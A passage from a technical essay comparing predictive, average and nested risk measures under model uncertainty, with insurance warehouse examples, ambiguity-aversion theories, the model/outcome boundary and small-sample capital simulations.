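The classical versions use no prior. They fix the true parameters and require the limit to succeed often enough over repeated samples, whatever the parameters are. A Bayesian limit may fail this requirement, but it meets it with the prior $1/\sigma$ and normal losses, because the same $t$ and noncentral $t$ distributions describe both the posterior and the repeated samples. The percentages in the table above are therefore also long-run frequencies for any fixed $\mu$ and $\sigma$. For other priors and models, Chen and van der Vaart prove agreement between the Bayesian and classical tolerance limits only for large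 samples and under regularity conditions.

### An exact rate for the predictive quantile

In *Failure Probability Under Parameter Uncertainty*, Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010) extend the exact result for the predictive quantile to many other distributions. They take the position of a regulator who supervises many insurers. Each insurer computes its capital from its own random sample, so the capital is random too. The regulator cares about the fraction of insurers whose loss exceeds their capital.

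Take exponential losses with an unknown mean. With $n$ past losses, the plug-in VaR at level $\alpha$ fails at the rate

$$\Big[1 + \frac1n \log\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\Big]^{-n},$$

which is 2.3% for ten losses at level 0.99. The rate doesn't depend on the true mean. With a prior proportional to one over the mean, the predictive is a Pareto distribution, whose tail is much heavier than an exponential one, and the predictive VaR is 5.85 times the sample mean, compared with 4.61 for the plug-in. Losses exceed it exactly 1% of the time.

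Gerrard and Tsanakas prove the same exactness for every location-scale family (a set of distributions that differ only by a shift and a change of scale) and for increasing transformations of such families. This covers the lognormal, Weibull and one-parameter Pareto distributions. The proof uses the fact that doubling every past loss and adding 5 also doubles the predictive quantile and adds 5. The next loss changes in the same way, so the failure rate must be the same for all parameters. If the prior were an ordinary probability distribution, the failure rate averaged over it would be 1%, so this constant rate would be 1% too. But the prior $1/\sigma$ has infinite total weight, so Gerrard and Tsanakas finish the proof with a theorem from the literature on predictive inference.

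A regulator could get the same result by keeping the plug-in method and raising the level. With a sample of ten exponential losses, the plug-in VaR at 0.9971 equals the predictive VaR at 0.99. Gerrard and Tsanakas prefer the predictive method because the adjusted level depends on each insurer's sample size and type of distribution, so a regulator would have to defend setting a different level for each firm.

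Bignozzi and Tsanakas (2016), in *Model uncertainty in risk capital measurement*, measure the risk that remains after an insurer has set its capital this way. This residual estimation risk is $\rho(X - C)$, where $X$ is the next loss and $C$ is the capital computed from random data, and it equals the further capital needed to make the position acceptable. With VaR at 0.99, a residual risk of zero corresponds to a failure rate of 1%, so the predictive quantile has zero residual risk for normal losses. In earlier work on risk measures beyond VaR, they found that for location-scale families, some capital estimator always has a residual risk of exactly zero.

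The claim about squared error is weaker in repeated samples. Over repeated samples of ten normal losses with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ fixed, the root-mean-square error in estimating the true VaR is $0.63\sigma$ for the plug-in figure and $0.69\sigma$ for the average risk, so the plug-in is the better estimate whatever the true parameters are. The average risk minimises the posterior expectation of squared error in money, and very large possible values of $\sigma$ dominate that expectation. If the squared error is divided by $\sigma^2$, the best multiple of $s$ is 2.26, even lower than the plug-in's 2.33. With a proper prior, the posterior mean would have the lowest squared error on average over the prior, but under the prior $1/\sigma$ that average is infinite for both figures.

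Smith (1997) compared predictive distributions with plug-in distributions under a variety of penalties, with particular attention to the tails, and concluded that the usual Bayesian method may well do worse than the plug-in. A more general Bayesian specification reversed this result in most cases. The figure that gives the exact failure rate is therefore not necessarily the most accurate estimate of the true quantile.

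### How fast the figures converge

As data accumulate, the three figures usually approach the true risk and each other, but at different speeds. Suppose for a moment that $\sigma$ is known and only the mean is uncertain, with posterior standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The formulas from the earlier normal example give

$$R_{\text{pred}} - R_{\text{avg}} = z\sigma\Big(\sqrt{1+\tfrac1n}-1\Big) \approx \frac{z\sigma}{2n}, \qquad R_{\text{nest}} - R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{z_\beta\,\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

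where $z_\beta$ is the normal quantile at the outer level. Blending averages over means that are too high and means that are too low. Their first-order effects cancel, leaving a term proportional to the posterior variance, which shrinks like $1/n$. A nested quantile instead takes a model a fixed number of posterior standard deviations towards the bad side, and the standard deviation shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$.

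The same rates appear when both parameters are unknown. Here are the multiples of $s$ for VaR at 0.99:

| Losses observed | Average | Predictive | Nested at 95% | Predictive minus average | Nested minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.98 | 0.41 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 2.34 | 2.38 | 2.68 | 0.032 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.43 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

For large $n$, the first gap approaches $3.15s/n$ and the second $3.17s/\sqrt n$.

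Wu, Zhu and Zhou (2016), in *A Bayesian Risk Approach to Data-driven Stochastic Optimization*, prove general limits for an inner expectation. Let $H(\theta)$ be the expected loss of a fixed decision under model $\theta$, and let $H^*$ be its true value. As $n$ grows,

$$\sqrt n\,\big(E_\pi[H(\theta)] - H^*\big) \Rightarrow N(0,\sigma_H^2), \qquad \sqrt n\,\big(\mathrm{VaR}_\beta[H(\theta)] - H^*\big) \Rightarrow N(z_\beta\sigma_H,\,\sigma_H^2).$$

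The arrow means that the distribution over repeated data sets approaches the normal distribution on the right. The constant $\sigma_H$ is larger when the expected loss is more sensitive to the parameters, and smaller when each observation gives more information about them. An outer VaR at 0.95 adds about $1.645\,\sigma_H/\sqrt n$ to the average, and an outer CVaR at 0.95 adds about $2.06\,\sigma_H/\sqrt n$. Wu and colleagues interpret this added term as a multiple of the half-width of a confidence interval for the true expected loss. An outer mean plus variance has the same limit as the plain mean, because the posterior variance shrinks like $1/n$, which is faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

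The limits also show that all these figures still have a random error of order $1/\sqrt n$ from the sample. With 100 normal losses, the standard error of the estimated VaR is about $0.19s$, six times the gap between the predictive and average figures, so sampling error matters much more than the choice between them.

If the list of models is finite, the weights of the wrong ones shrink exponentially as data accumulate. Suppose the mild warehouse model is true. Each further building-year of records raises its log odds by 0.211 on average, so after twenty building-years the harsh model typically has a posterior probability of about 0.5%. At level 0.9, the average CVaR is then 22.1 million, the predictive CVaR is 22.2 million, and the nested CVaR, with outer level also 0.9, is 22.9 million. Replacing the outer CVaR with a VaR at 0.9 gives 22 million, which is the mild model's CVaR.

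Ma and colleagues prove convergence for sequential decisions with a nested risk, provided that the posterior concentrates on the true parameter and the inner risk measure varies continuously there. Without continuity, convergence can fail. For example, if a loss of 100 has a true probability of exactly 0.1 and the inner measure is VaR at 0.9, the true VaR is 0, but it would be 100 for any higher probability. The posterior always has some weight on both sides of 0.1, and its weight above 0.1 does not converge as data accumulate. The average VaR is 100 times that weight, so it keeps moving between 0 and 100.

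### When the true model is not a candidate

Wu and colleagues assume that the true distribution belongs to the family. Gerrard and Tsanakas assume this too, and suggest that their failure rates may therefore be a best case. If the assumption is false, more data can make the claims less reliable.

Suppose the losses are exponential with mean 1, but the analyst considers only normal models. The true VaR at 0.99 is 4.61. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the normal distribution with the true mean and standard deviation, which are both 1. The VaR of that distribution is 3.33, so the risk of the predictive, the average risk and the nested risk all converge to 3.33. Losses exceed that level 3.6% of the time instead of 1%.

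The nested VaR, which has a confidence level attached, fares worst. Suppose the sample mean and standard deviation both equal 1. After ten losses, the nested VaR at 95% confidence is 4.98, which is above the true value. After 1,000 losses it is 3.43, which is far below, yet the posterior probability that the true VaR is higher is still only 5%. The wide margin in the small sample covered the misfit by accident. Raising the confidence to 99.9% wouldn't fix this, since the nested VaR would rise only to about 3.5. The outer measure guards against error in choosing among the candidate normal distributions, and after 1,000 losses the analyst has almost no doubt about which one fits best.

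Bignozzi and Tsanakas also warn that methods using a set of candidate models can mislead when none of the models describes the data well. An analyst can at least check the predictive claim by counting later losses. About 36 of the next 1,000 losses would exceed a figure that only 10 should exceed, and an analyst who sees this can add a skewed distribution to the list of candidates. This check isn't possible for a catastrophe that has never happened.

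### A remote catastrophe

Suppose a model with posterior probability 0.001 predicts a sure loss of 1,000,000, and all other models predict no loss. Under every risk measure in the comparison, the risk of a sure loss equals the loss itself, so the risk is 1,000,000 for the first model and 0 for the others.

The average risk is $0.001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}000$. Under the predictive, the catastrophe makes up a tenth of the worst 1% of outcomes, so CVaR at 0.99 is 100,000. An outer VaR at 0.99 gives 0, because the models with no loss have more than 99% of the posterior probability.

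All three claims are correct. The posterior mean of the true risk is 1,000, although the true risk cannot be close to that. The worst 1% of outcomes average 100,000. Someone can be 99.9% confident that the true risk is no higher than 0. Under the lopsided penalty, 0 is the best estimate unless underestimates are penalized more than 999 times as heavily as overestimates.

The figures react very differently to the probability of the catastrophic model:

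| Probability of the catastrophic model | Average risk | Predictive CVaR at 0.99 | Outer VaR at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Nested CVaR at 0.99 would give the same figures as the predictive CVaR, because there is no outcome risk within either model.

The earlier result by Shapiro and Li, that a tiny change in the probabilities can raise some risk measures by any amount, rests on an inequality about contamination that applies here directly. To contaminate a distribution $P$ is to replace a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of it with a sure loss $\kappa$. If the risk measure is concave in the distribution and gives a sure loss its own value, then

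$$\rho\big((1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon\,\delta_\kappa\big) \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\,\rho(P) + \varepsilon\,\kappa,$$

where $\delta_\kappa$ is the sure loss. With no loss under $P$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\kappa = 1{,}000{,}000$, the right side is 1,000, which is exactly the average risk.

Shapiro and Li extend the inequality to any maximum of concave measures. Under a technical condition, it therefore applies to coherent measures that depend only on the distribution, including those that are not themselves concave, such as expectiles. It does not apply to VaR as long as $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the tail fraction, however large $\kappa$ is.

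The paper's example uses a loss of 1 or 0, but its definition and results don't match. The definition makes $\tau$ the probability of 0, while the formulas for VaR and CVaR treat it as the probability of 1. If $p$ is the probability of losing 1, the correct VaR and CVaR curves have the same shapes as those for the earlier loss of 100. With a tail fraction of 0.01, VaR jumps from 0 to 1 once $p$ exceeds 0.01, while CVaR is $100p$ up to that point and 1 beyond it. Multiplied by a million, these are the last two columns of the table. The correction doesn't change the paper's conclusion, because replacing $\tau$ with $1-\tau$ affects neither the jump in VaR nor the concavity of CVaR.

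The outer VaR depends only on whether the catastrophic model's probability is above 1%. The average risk and the CVaR depend on the probability itself, and the CVaR magnifies any error in it. If the 0.001 could as easily have been 0.0005 or 0.002, the predictive CVaR could be anywhere from 50,000 to 200,000. People can seldom estimate such a probability to within a factor of two, which is a reason to distrust the precise figure, but that doesn't make 0 a better guide to what to prepare for.

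Years without a loss quickly lower the catastrophic model's probability only if the model predicts a high chance of loss each year. One loss-free year would rule out the model above. Suppose instead that it predicts a 1% chance of losing 1,000,000 each year. The average and predictive CVaRs at 0.99 are then both 1,000, and nested CVaR with both levels at 0.99 is 100,000. After a century without a loss, the model's probability has fallen only from 0.001 to about 0.00037, and the nested CVaR is still about 37,000. Reducing the model's probability tenfold would take about 230 loss-free years.

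## Should uncertainty about the model be charged separately?

Two assumptions support using the risk of the predictive. The first, called reduction, is that a two-stage lottery is worth the same as a one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. The second is that the posterior gives the user's actual probabilities for the models. The insurer with two warehouse models then faces a two-stage lottery, in which first a model is drawn, the mild one with probability 0.75 or the harsh one with probability 0.25, and then a payout is drawn from that model. By reduction, this is worth the same as a single draw from the predictive. The insurer already measures the risk of a single draw with $\rho$, so the risk of the policy must be $\rho(\bar P)$.

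The argument works for any risk measure, concave or not. Someone who prefers the average or nested risk has to reject reduction, deny that the posterior gives probabilities, or be answering another question, such as how large the true model's risk is.

### Two stages or one

Reduction is hardest to reject when the odds at both stages are known. A computer that draws a model and then a payout produces each payout as often as one that draws directly from the mixture, and only the payout costs the insurer anything. Yet the earlier 1% chance of losing 100 had a nested CVaR of 100 when described in two stages, but only 10 when described in one. An insurer that acted on those figures would pay up to 90 to replace the two draws with one.

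A defender of nesting can answer that the stages differ because study can reduce model uncertainty, and that possibility does matter for decisions. Suppose the insurer can charge a premium of 6 million for the warehouse and cares only about expected profit. If it writes the policy now, it expects to earn $6 - 5.15 = 0.85$ million. If an inspection could reveal the true model, the insurer would write the policy only under the mild one and expect to earn $0.75 \times (6-3.2) = 2.1$ million. The inspection is therefore worth up to 1.25 million. It would be worth nothing to an insurer that already knew the mixture's payout probabilities to be the true ones, so the value of an inspection can't be calculated from the predictive alone.

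But this is a reason to compare writing now with inspecting before deciding, and it doesn't make writing now any riskier. If the insurer has to sign today, an inspection next month doesn't change today's odds. A surcharge would also be the wrong size, because nested CVaR at 0.9 exceeds the CVaR of the predictive by 6 million whether an inspection is cheap, expensive or impossible.

Model errors are also shared across uses. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, stress that such uncertainty can make random events dependent, and that an analyst who mistakes the type of uncertainty may miss this dependence. The joint predictive for all the uses includes it, as in the medical pump example, so the remedy is to apply the risk measure to the total across uses.

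### Distrusting the weights

The assumption about the posterior is easier to attack. A casino knows the odds of its roulette wheel from many thousands of spins, while the insurer's 25% for the harsh model comes from a prior and some claims on similar buildings. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys theories of beliefs that no single prior can express. Someone with such beliefs has no single posterior, and so no single predictive.

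A Bayesian would reply that distrust without a direction averages out. Suppose the insurer thinks the right weight for the harsh model is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.35. The predictive is linear in the weight, so only the average weight, 0.25, matters, and the CVaR at 0.9 is still 34 million. If the distrust has a direction, perhaps because insurers have usually been too optimistic about batteries, the insurer should change the weight.

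An insurer that does not want to put probabilities on the weight can take the worst case over the range. With weight $w$ on the harsh model, the CVaR of the predictive is $22 + 48w$ million for $w$ up to 0.375, so the worst case is 38.8 million, at $w = 0.35$. This is still the risk of a mixture, but with cautious weights. Nested risk instead applies an outer CVaR to the two models' CVaRs. If the outer CVaR allows the harsh model's weight to rise to 0.35, the result is $0.65 \times 22 + 0.35 \times 40 = 28.3$ million, which is less than the 34 million the insurer would report if it trusted its weights completely.

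The same order holds whenever the inner risk measure is concave in the distribution. Over any set of possible model weights, the riskiest mixture has at least as high a risk as the highest weighted average of the per-model risks. Distrust of the posterior is therefore a reason to use a more pessimistic mixture, but computing each model's risk separately needs some further justification.

Shen, Van Oosten and Wang (2024), in *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures*, drop only part of the requirement that losses with the same distribution have the same risk. They keep it for losses whose distributions the user is confident of. Their example is a firm with plenty of data on its property insurance and little on a recently listed stock. Even if the firm's probability model gives the stock the same loss distribution as a position based on the insurance losses, they consider it unreasonable to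 require the two to have the same risk. They also point to the 2008 financial crisis, when companies underestimated the losses on mortgage-backed securities and held too little capital.

The crisis is strong evidence against relying on a single fitted model, but weaker evidence against using the predictive, because a mixture that gave substantial weight to a model with high default rates would have had a heavier tail. The predictive would have failed only if the mixture had left out such a model or given it far too little weight.

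### Charging more for unknown odds

Ellsberg (1961) described choices that no single set of probabilities can explain. In a version with losses, a ball drawn from an urn is red with probability 1/3, and otherwise black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone who dislikes unknown odds would rather lose 10 on red than on black. They would also rather lose 10 on "black or yellow", which has a known probability of 2/3, than on "red or yellow". Under a single set of probabilities, the first choice implies that red is less likely than black, and the second implies that red is more likely.

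Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, designed a theory that permits such choices. "Ambiguity" is the economists' word for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The theory has one utility function, $u$, for outcomes with known odds and another, $v$, for uncertainty about which model is right. In terms of losses, the per-model risk $r_\theta$ is the sure loss that is as bad as $X$ under model $\theta$, and the overall risk $R$ is the sure loss that is as bad as the uncertain $r_\theta$:

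$$u(-r_\theta) = E_\theta[u(-X)], \qquad v(-R) = \int v(-r_\theta)\,\pi(d\theta).$$

This is nested risk with expected utility in both layers. It follows from three assumptions: people evaluate lotteries with known odds by expected utility; they also evaluate bets on which model is right by expected utility, possibly with a different utility function; and they regard a position as equivalent to a bet on the models that costs them $r_\theta$ if model $\theta$ is right. Klibanoff and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to verify which model is right, and so to settle such a bet. They answer that the bets can instead be on verifiable events associated with the models, such as which of several experts is best informed.

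To see when this is a surcharge, define $\varphi = v \circ u^{-1}$, which converts one utility scale into the other. If $v$ is more concave than $u$, then $\varphi$ is concave and Jensen's inequality gives

$$\int \varphi\big(E_\theta[u(-X)]\big)\,\pi(d\theta) \;\le\; \varphi\big(E_{\bar P}[u(-X)]\big).$$

The left side is $v(-R)$, and the right side is the corresponding value for the risk of the predictive. Lower utility means higher risk, so in this theory the nested risk is at least the risk of the predictive for someone who dislikes ambiguity. If $\varphi$ is linear, the two are always equal and reduction holds. Nested CVaR, however, can be lower than the CVaR of the predictive, as the fund's contract showed.

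With exponential utilities, the theory gives the nested entropic risk from before, and $\varphi$ is concave when the outer parameter is at least as large as the inner one. For the warehouse, an outer parameter twice the inner one gave a surcharge of 1.9 million for model uncertainty. The average risk is the limiting case in which $v$ is linear, which makes $\varphi$ convex. Klibanoff and colleagues classify a convex $\varphi$ as ambiguity-loving. The average therefore charges less for doubt about the model than for the same doubt in a lottery with known odds, although an analyst might choose it because it seems neutral about the models.

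The theory also reproduces the choices about the urn. Suppose the balls that aren't red are either all black or all yellow, with equal probability, and take the mean as the inner measure and entropic risk at 0.1 as the outer one. A bet that loses 10 if the ball drawn is red has a risk of 3.33, compared with 3.88 if the losing color is black. The risk is 6.67 if the bet loses on black or yellow, and 7.21 if it loses on red or yellow.

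In the working version of their paper, Klibanoff and colleagues give a reason for being more averse to uncertainty about the model than to outcome risk. They imagine someone whose best guess is that a particular expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed. This person considers the guess much less informed than a 20% chance in a lottery with known odds, and so wants to act more cautiously. A critic would answer that how well informed a probability is determines how far new evidence should move it, but doesn't affect what a single bet is worth today. The critic might add that the risks for black and yellow are 3.88 each, which sum to 7.76, more than the 6.67 for losing on either.

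That last complaint is weak, because someone who bears the loss on both colours is no longer exposed to the unknown proportions. The sum can be lower for the same reason that diversification lowers risk. The critic's point about information is more serious. The disagreement is ultimately about whether the quality of the evidence should affect a decision other than through the probabilities.

Segal's two-stage theory (1987) uses only one attitude to uncertainty. Segal treated a bet with unknown odds as a two-stage lottery, replaced each possible second-stage lottery with a sure amount of equal value, and evaluated the result by the same rule, which weights outcomes by their rank, as CVaR does. When the stages are kept separate in this way and the weights meet certain conditions, a bet with unknown odds is worth less than one with known odds. Nested CVaR with the same level at both stages has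 this structure, but it doesn't always penalise model uncertainty. Segal's theory explains how keeping the stages separate can produce a dislike of unknown odds, but it doesn't show that anyone should keep them separate.

### Updating and information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature: A Critical Assessment*, argue that preferences like these cause problems when information arrives. Suppose the person facing the urn learns that the ball isn't yellow. Losing on "red or yellow" now means losing on red, and losing on "black or yellow" means losing on black, so the two pairs of options are now the same. But the person had planned to take red in one pair and "black or yellow", which now means black, in the other. Whichever colour they now prefer, they will want to abandon one of the two plans.

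With the numbers above, learning that the ball is not yellow raises the probability that there are no yellow balls from 1/2 to 3/4, by Bayes' rule. The risk of losing is now 5.46 on red and 5.37 on black, so someone who had planned to take red switches to black. If they choose without the information, they take red, with a risk of 3.33. If they will learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing, they know they will end up with black, which has a risk of 3.88 today. They would therefore pay up to 0.55 to avoid the information. An expected-utility maximiser who uses the predictive would never pay to avoid information that affects only their own choice.

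There are several replies, each with a drawback. Siniscalchi (2009) argues that people can foresee their later choices and plan around them, so paying for a commitment need not be irrational. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) preserve the original plan by letting the update depend on it, so consequences that can no longer occur still affect the decision. Epstein and Schneider (2003) identify sets of models for which plans based on the worst case over models remain consistent, provided the structure and timing of the information are fixed in advance.

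This criticism also applies to the predictive, unless it is combined with expected utility. As the fund's contract showed, learning which model is true can reverse a preference based on predictive CVaR. Nested risk can't produce that reversal, because a monotone outer measure never ranks a position as riskier than another if its risk is lower under every model. But learning something about the outcome can upset a plan based on nested risk, as it did for the person facing the urn. A user who wants neither kind of information to upset a plan has to give up both CVaR and nesting. By the earlier theorem on time consistency, the only remaining measures that shift with constants are then essentially the entropic family.

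### What people do with two-stage lotteries

Halevy (2007) tested whether people who dislike unknown odds also fail to reduce compound lotteries with known odds to a single probability. Participants could bet on the colour of a ball drawn from each of four urns, and named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Each urn held ten balls, each red or black. The first urn held five of each colour, and the second held an unknown mixture. The number of red balls in the third was drawn at random, with every number from 0 to 10 equally likely. The fourth was equally likely to hold ten red balls or ten black ones. By reduction, a bet on any urn except the second has a winning probability of 1/2. The prize was \$2 for 104 participants and \$20 for another 38.

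Only 23 of the 142 participants gave the three known urns the same price, and 22 of those 23 also gave that price to the unknown urn. Of the other 119, only 6 priced the unknown urn the same as the one with five balls of each colour. Segal's theory fits this pattern well, because in it the dislike of unknown odds comes from a failure of reduction. In the smooth model, either can occur without the other.

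Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015) compared how participants valued simple, compound and ambiguous bets, and varied the probability of winning. Participants valued compound bets differently from simple bets with the same final odds, and became more averse to compound bets as the probability of winning increased. The link between reducing compound lotteries and being neutral about ambiguity was weaker than in Halevy's data.

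Both experiments measured behaviour, so they cannot settle what a rational insurer should do. A participant who asked a lower price for a 50% chance because it came in two stages may have cared about the stages or may have got the arithmetic wrong. The bets also offered modest gains, whereas the insurer faces a rare large loss.

### Where the model ends and the outcome begins

To compute an average or nested risk, an analyst first has to decide which unknown facts belong to the model and which to the outcome. Let $Y$ stand for everything that the analyst counts as part of the model, and let $P_Y$ be the distribution of the loss given $Y$. The average risk is

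$$A(Y) = E\big[\rho(P_Y)\big].$$

If $Y$ contains no information, the only model is the predictive, and $A(Y) = \rho(\bar P)$. At the other extreme, $Y$ is the loss itself, so each model predicts a sure loss and the average risk is the expected loss, $E[X]$.

Now suppose that $Z$ contains everything in $Y$ and some further detail. By the law of total probability, each coarse model is a mixture of finer ones:

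$$P_y = \int P_z\,\Pr(dz \mid Y=y).$$

If $\rho$ is concave in the distribution, the risk of this mixture is at least the average risk of its components:

$$\rho(P_y) \;\ge\; \int \rho(P_z)\,\Pr(dz \mid Y=y).$$

Averaging both sides over $Y$ gives $A(Y) \ge A(Z)$. Refining the models can therefore lower the average risk but never raise it. The risk of the predictive does not change, because the finer and coarser models average to the same $\bar P$.

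For the warehouse, suppose the spread of a fire depends on a sprinkler valve. If the valve is stuck, any fire destroys the building, and if it works, a fire burns one bay. Under the mild model, a fire has probability 0.2 and the valve is stuck with probability 0.2. Under the harsh model, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4. Multiplying them gives the same payout probabilities as before. Here are the risks in millions, with every CVaR at level 0.9:

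| What counts as the model | Average CVaR | Nested CVaR | CVaR of the predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Mild or harsh | 26.5 | 40 | 34 |
| Mild or harsh, and the state of the valve | 17.5 | 40 | 34 |
| The payout itself | 5.15 | 34 | 34 |

The insurer's evidence and its probability for each payout are the same in every row. If its capital requirement were the average CVaR, it could reduce the requirement from 26.5 to 17.5 million by having its engineers describe the valve as part of the model, even if nobody inspected the valve. The nested CVaR rises and then falls back to the predictive figure, because at each extreme one of the two layers contains no uncertainty. VaR isn't concave, so refining the models can raise or lower its average. At level 0.9, the average VaR rises from 10 to 17.5 million, stays there when the engineers add the valve, and ends at 5.15 million.

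*A Bayesian Approach to Incorporate Model Ambiguity in a Dynamic Risk Measure* (Bäuerle and Mundt, 2008) uses a coin game from Artzner that shows how strange the effect can be. The paper's version has winnings, but the game works equally well with losses. Someone tosses a fair coin three times. One contract loses 100 if the last toss is heads, and another loses 100 if at least two tosses are heads, so each has a 50% chance of losing. Bäuerle and Mundt average the risk over what the player will know just before the last toss, so the first two tosses serve as the model.

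With CVaR at 0.9, the contract on the last toss has an average risk of 100, because its chance of losing is still 50% after the first two tosses. The contract on two heads has an average risk of 75, because it cannot lose if the first two tosses are tails, which has probability 1/4. The CVaR of the predictive is 100 for both contracts.

Now suppose the coin may be biased, with every probability of heads equally likely. The first two tosses then match more often, and the probability that both are tails rises to 1/3. The average risk of the contract on two heads falls to 66.7, although its overall chance of losing is still 50%. Bäuerle and Mundt found the same effect with their own measure, a weighted combination of the expected loss and CVaR. They call it surprising that adding uncertainty about a parameter can lower the risk, and they prove that it never raises the risk in a standard binomial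 model of a stock price.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by collecting data or refining the models, and aleatory otherwise. Chabridon (2020), in a set of lecture slides, reads them as making the distinction more the analyst's decision than a matter of nature. By their criterion, the state of the valve is outcome risk until someone devises a test for it, and then becomes model uncertainty. The average CVaR would fall by 9 million on the day the test became available, even if nobody ever used it. Such changes are harmless when the classification is used to show engineers where further work could help, but they make it a poor basis for a capital requirement.

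Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, treat outcome risk as a property of the structure and model uncertainty as a property of the observer. They hold that mixing the two can bias an analysis. In their example, a structure's strength and the load on it are both normally distributed. The strength has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and the load has mean 20 and standard deviation 4. The probability of failure is about 0.27%, but if the means and standard deviations are uncertain, so is that probability.

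This division makes sense for a long series of similar structures, where 0.27% is a frequency. For one standing structure, the strength is a fixed number that a thorough enough test could reveal, so what was outcome risk for the series becomes ignorance about that structure. Li and colleagues say that telling the two apart during modelling is challenging. A blog post on machine learning, ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, goes further and compares the categories to clouds that lose their boundaries as one approaches.

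An analyst can at least check whether the classification of the uncertain inputs matters. PNNL, an American national laboratory, did this for a safety study by asking whether the study's conclusions would change if the inputs were classified differently. An insurer with 20 million to back the warehouse policy would find that the classification matters if it used the average CVaR, which is 26.5 million under one classification and 17.5 million under the other. It would refuse the policy in the first case and write it in the second. If it used the predictive, it would refuse the policy under either classification.

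Another way to fix the boundary is to specify what could be learned from data. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, study a case of the smooth model in which the decision maker believes that the true probabilities could be recovered empirically. Unlimited records from similar warehouses would distinguish mild from harsh but would not show the state of the valve in this building. If those records define the model, the average CVaR is 26.5 million. Unlimited records from this building, with the valve left as it is, would also show the valve's state, and if they define the model, the average is 17.5 million. An insurer that reports an average risk therefore has to state which records define its model.

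## Measured comparisons in insurance, flood design and reinforcement learning

The most direct comparison of two of the three criteria is in a doctoral thesis, *Contributions to solvency risk measurement*. Bignozzi (2012) computed both the average VaR and the VaR of the mixture from the same simulated losses and found almost no difference. Most of the other experiments below compare one criterion with a plug-in estimate or a worst case, so they can show that allowing for model uncertainty helps, but not which way of allowing for it is best.

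### Insurance capital from small samples

A simulation can score a rule for setting capital because the experimenter knows the true distribution. Bignozzi and Tsanakas (2016) score a rule that sets capital $C$ against the next loss $X$ by its residual estimation risk, $\rho(X-C)$, introduced earlier. With VaR at 0.99, the score is the fixed amount an insurer would have to add to $C$, whatever its data, to reach a failure rate of 1%. It is positive if the rule sets too little capital and negative if it sets too much.

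They also use a stricter score, estimated capital risk, which is $\rho(-C)+\rho(X)$. With VaR at 0.99, it is the extra capital an insurer would need to be 99% sure of holding at least the true VaR.

The two scores differ greatly for historical simulation, which sets capital at a quantile of past losses without using a model. With 100 past losses, it uses the second largest as the VaR at 0.99, and the next loss exceeds this with probability 2/101, or about 2%. For lognormal losses with a true VaR of 172.03, the insurer would need another 11.22 of capital to cut the failure rate to 1%, but another 31.01 to be 99% sure of having enough. With 500 past losses, these amounts fall to 2.89 and 15.47. They shrink roughly like $1/n$ and $1/\sqrt n$, the rates found earlier for the predictive and nested margins.

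Their main experiment compares rules that use several candidate models. The true distribution is Weibull, lognormal or inverse gamma, each with mean 100 and standard deviation 25. The Weibull has the lightest tail and the inverse gamma the heaviest. The insurer's candidates are the gamma, lognormal and inverse gamma families, with known shapes and unknown scales. For each family, the insurer computes the predictive VaR, whose failure rate exactly matches the target if that family is the true one. It then uses either the highest of the three figures, the figure from the most probable family, or the average weighted by the families' posterior probabilities. The averaging rule therefore uses the predictive within each family and average risk across families.

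Here are the residual estimation risks:

| True distribution | True VaR at 0.99 | Past losses | Highest capital | Most probable family | Average capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 153.29 | 10 | −15.08 | −11.57 | −11.79 |
| | | 50 | −19.79 | −13.24 | −13.89 |
| | | 150 | −20.77 | −13.63 | −13.64 |
| Lognormal | 172.03 | 10 | −3.29 | −0.86 | 0.07 |
| | | 50 | −3.90 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| | | 150 | −4.09 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
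| Inverse gamma | 176.78 | 10 | −0.16 | 1.95 | 3.59 |
| | | 50 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 3.36 |
| | | 150 | 0.00 | 1.26 | 2.10 |

(Bignozzi and Tsanakas also express these amounts as percentages of the true VaR, but some of the percentages don't match. Those for the highest capital with Weibull losses, for example, use the lognormal VaR as the denominator.)

When the true family is a candidate, averaging gives capital within about 2% of the required amount. The errors are much larger for Weibull losses, which no candidate fits. With 140 Weibull losses, the gamma family has an average posterior weight of 0.985. A gamma distribution with the assumed shape and a mean of 100 has a VaR of about 167, which is 14 more than the Weibull losses require. Losses would exceed that capital only about 0.1% of the time. More data make the insurer more confident in the gamma family but do not correct its tail, so the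 excess capital persists.

Bignozzi and Tsanakas conclude that averaging has no obvious advantage over using the most probable family in this experiment. For inverse gamma losses, averaging leaves a larger shortfall because the lighter-tailed candidates lower the average.

Taking the highest capital is more cautious, but the excess depends on which models the insurer considers. In another of their experiments, the insurer considers every distribution with the sample's mean and standard deviation. The worst-case VaR at 0.99 is then 9.95 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.33 for a normal loss. With a sample of 100 normal losses, the residual estimation risk is −7.43 standard deviations.

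### Averaging capital or mixing distributions

The 2016 paper gives no results for the VaR of a mixture of the three families, because calculating it for every simulated data set took too much computing time. The paper mentions only that mixing and averaging gave similar results in other experiments.

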